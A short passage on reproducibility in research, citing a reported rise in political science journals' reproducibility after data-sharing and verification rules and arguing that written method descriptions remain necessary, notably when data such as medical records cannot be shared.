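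Deposited code also has to run. Xu and Yang report that full reproducibility in three leading political science journals rose from 29.6% to 79.8% after the journals introduced rules on data sharing and verification. Other changes over the same years may have contributed, but the rise is large enough to suggest that enforcing such rules is worth the effort.

The written description is still necessary, because rerunning a script cannot show whether it does what its authors intended. A good description is also the best substitute when authors cannot share their data, as with many medical records, because another team with access to the data can rebuild the analysis from the description.
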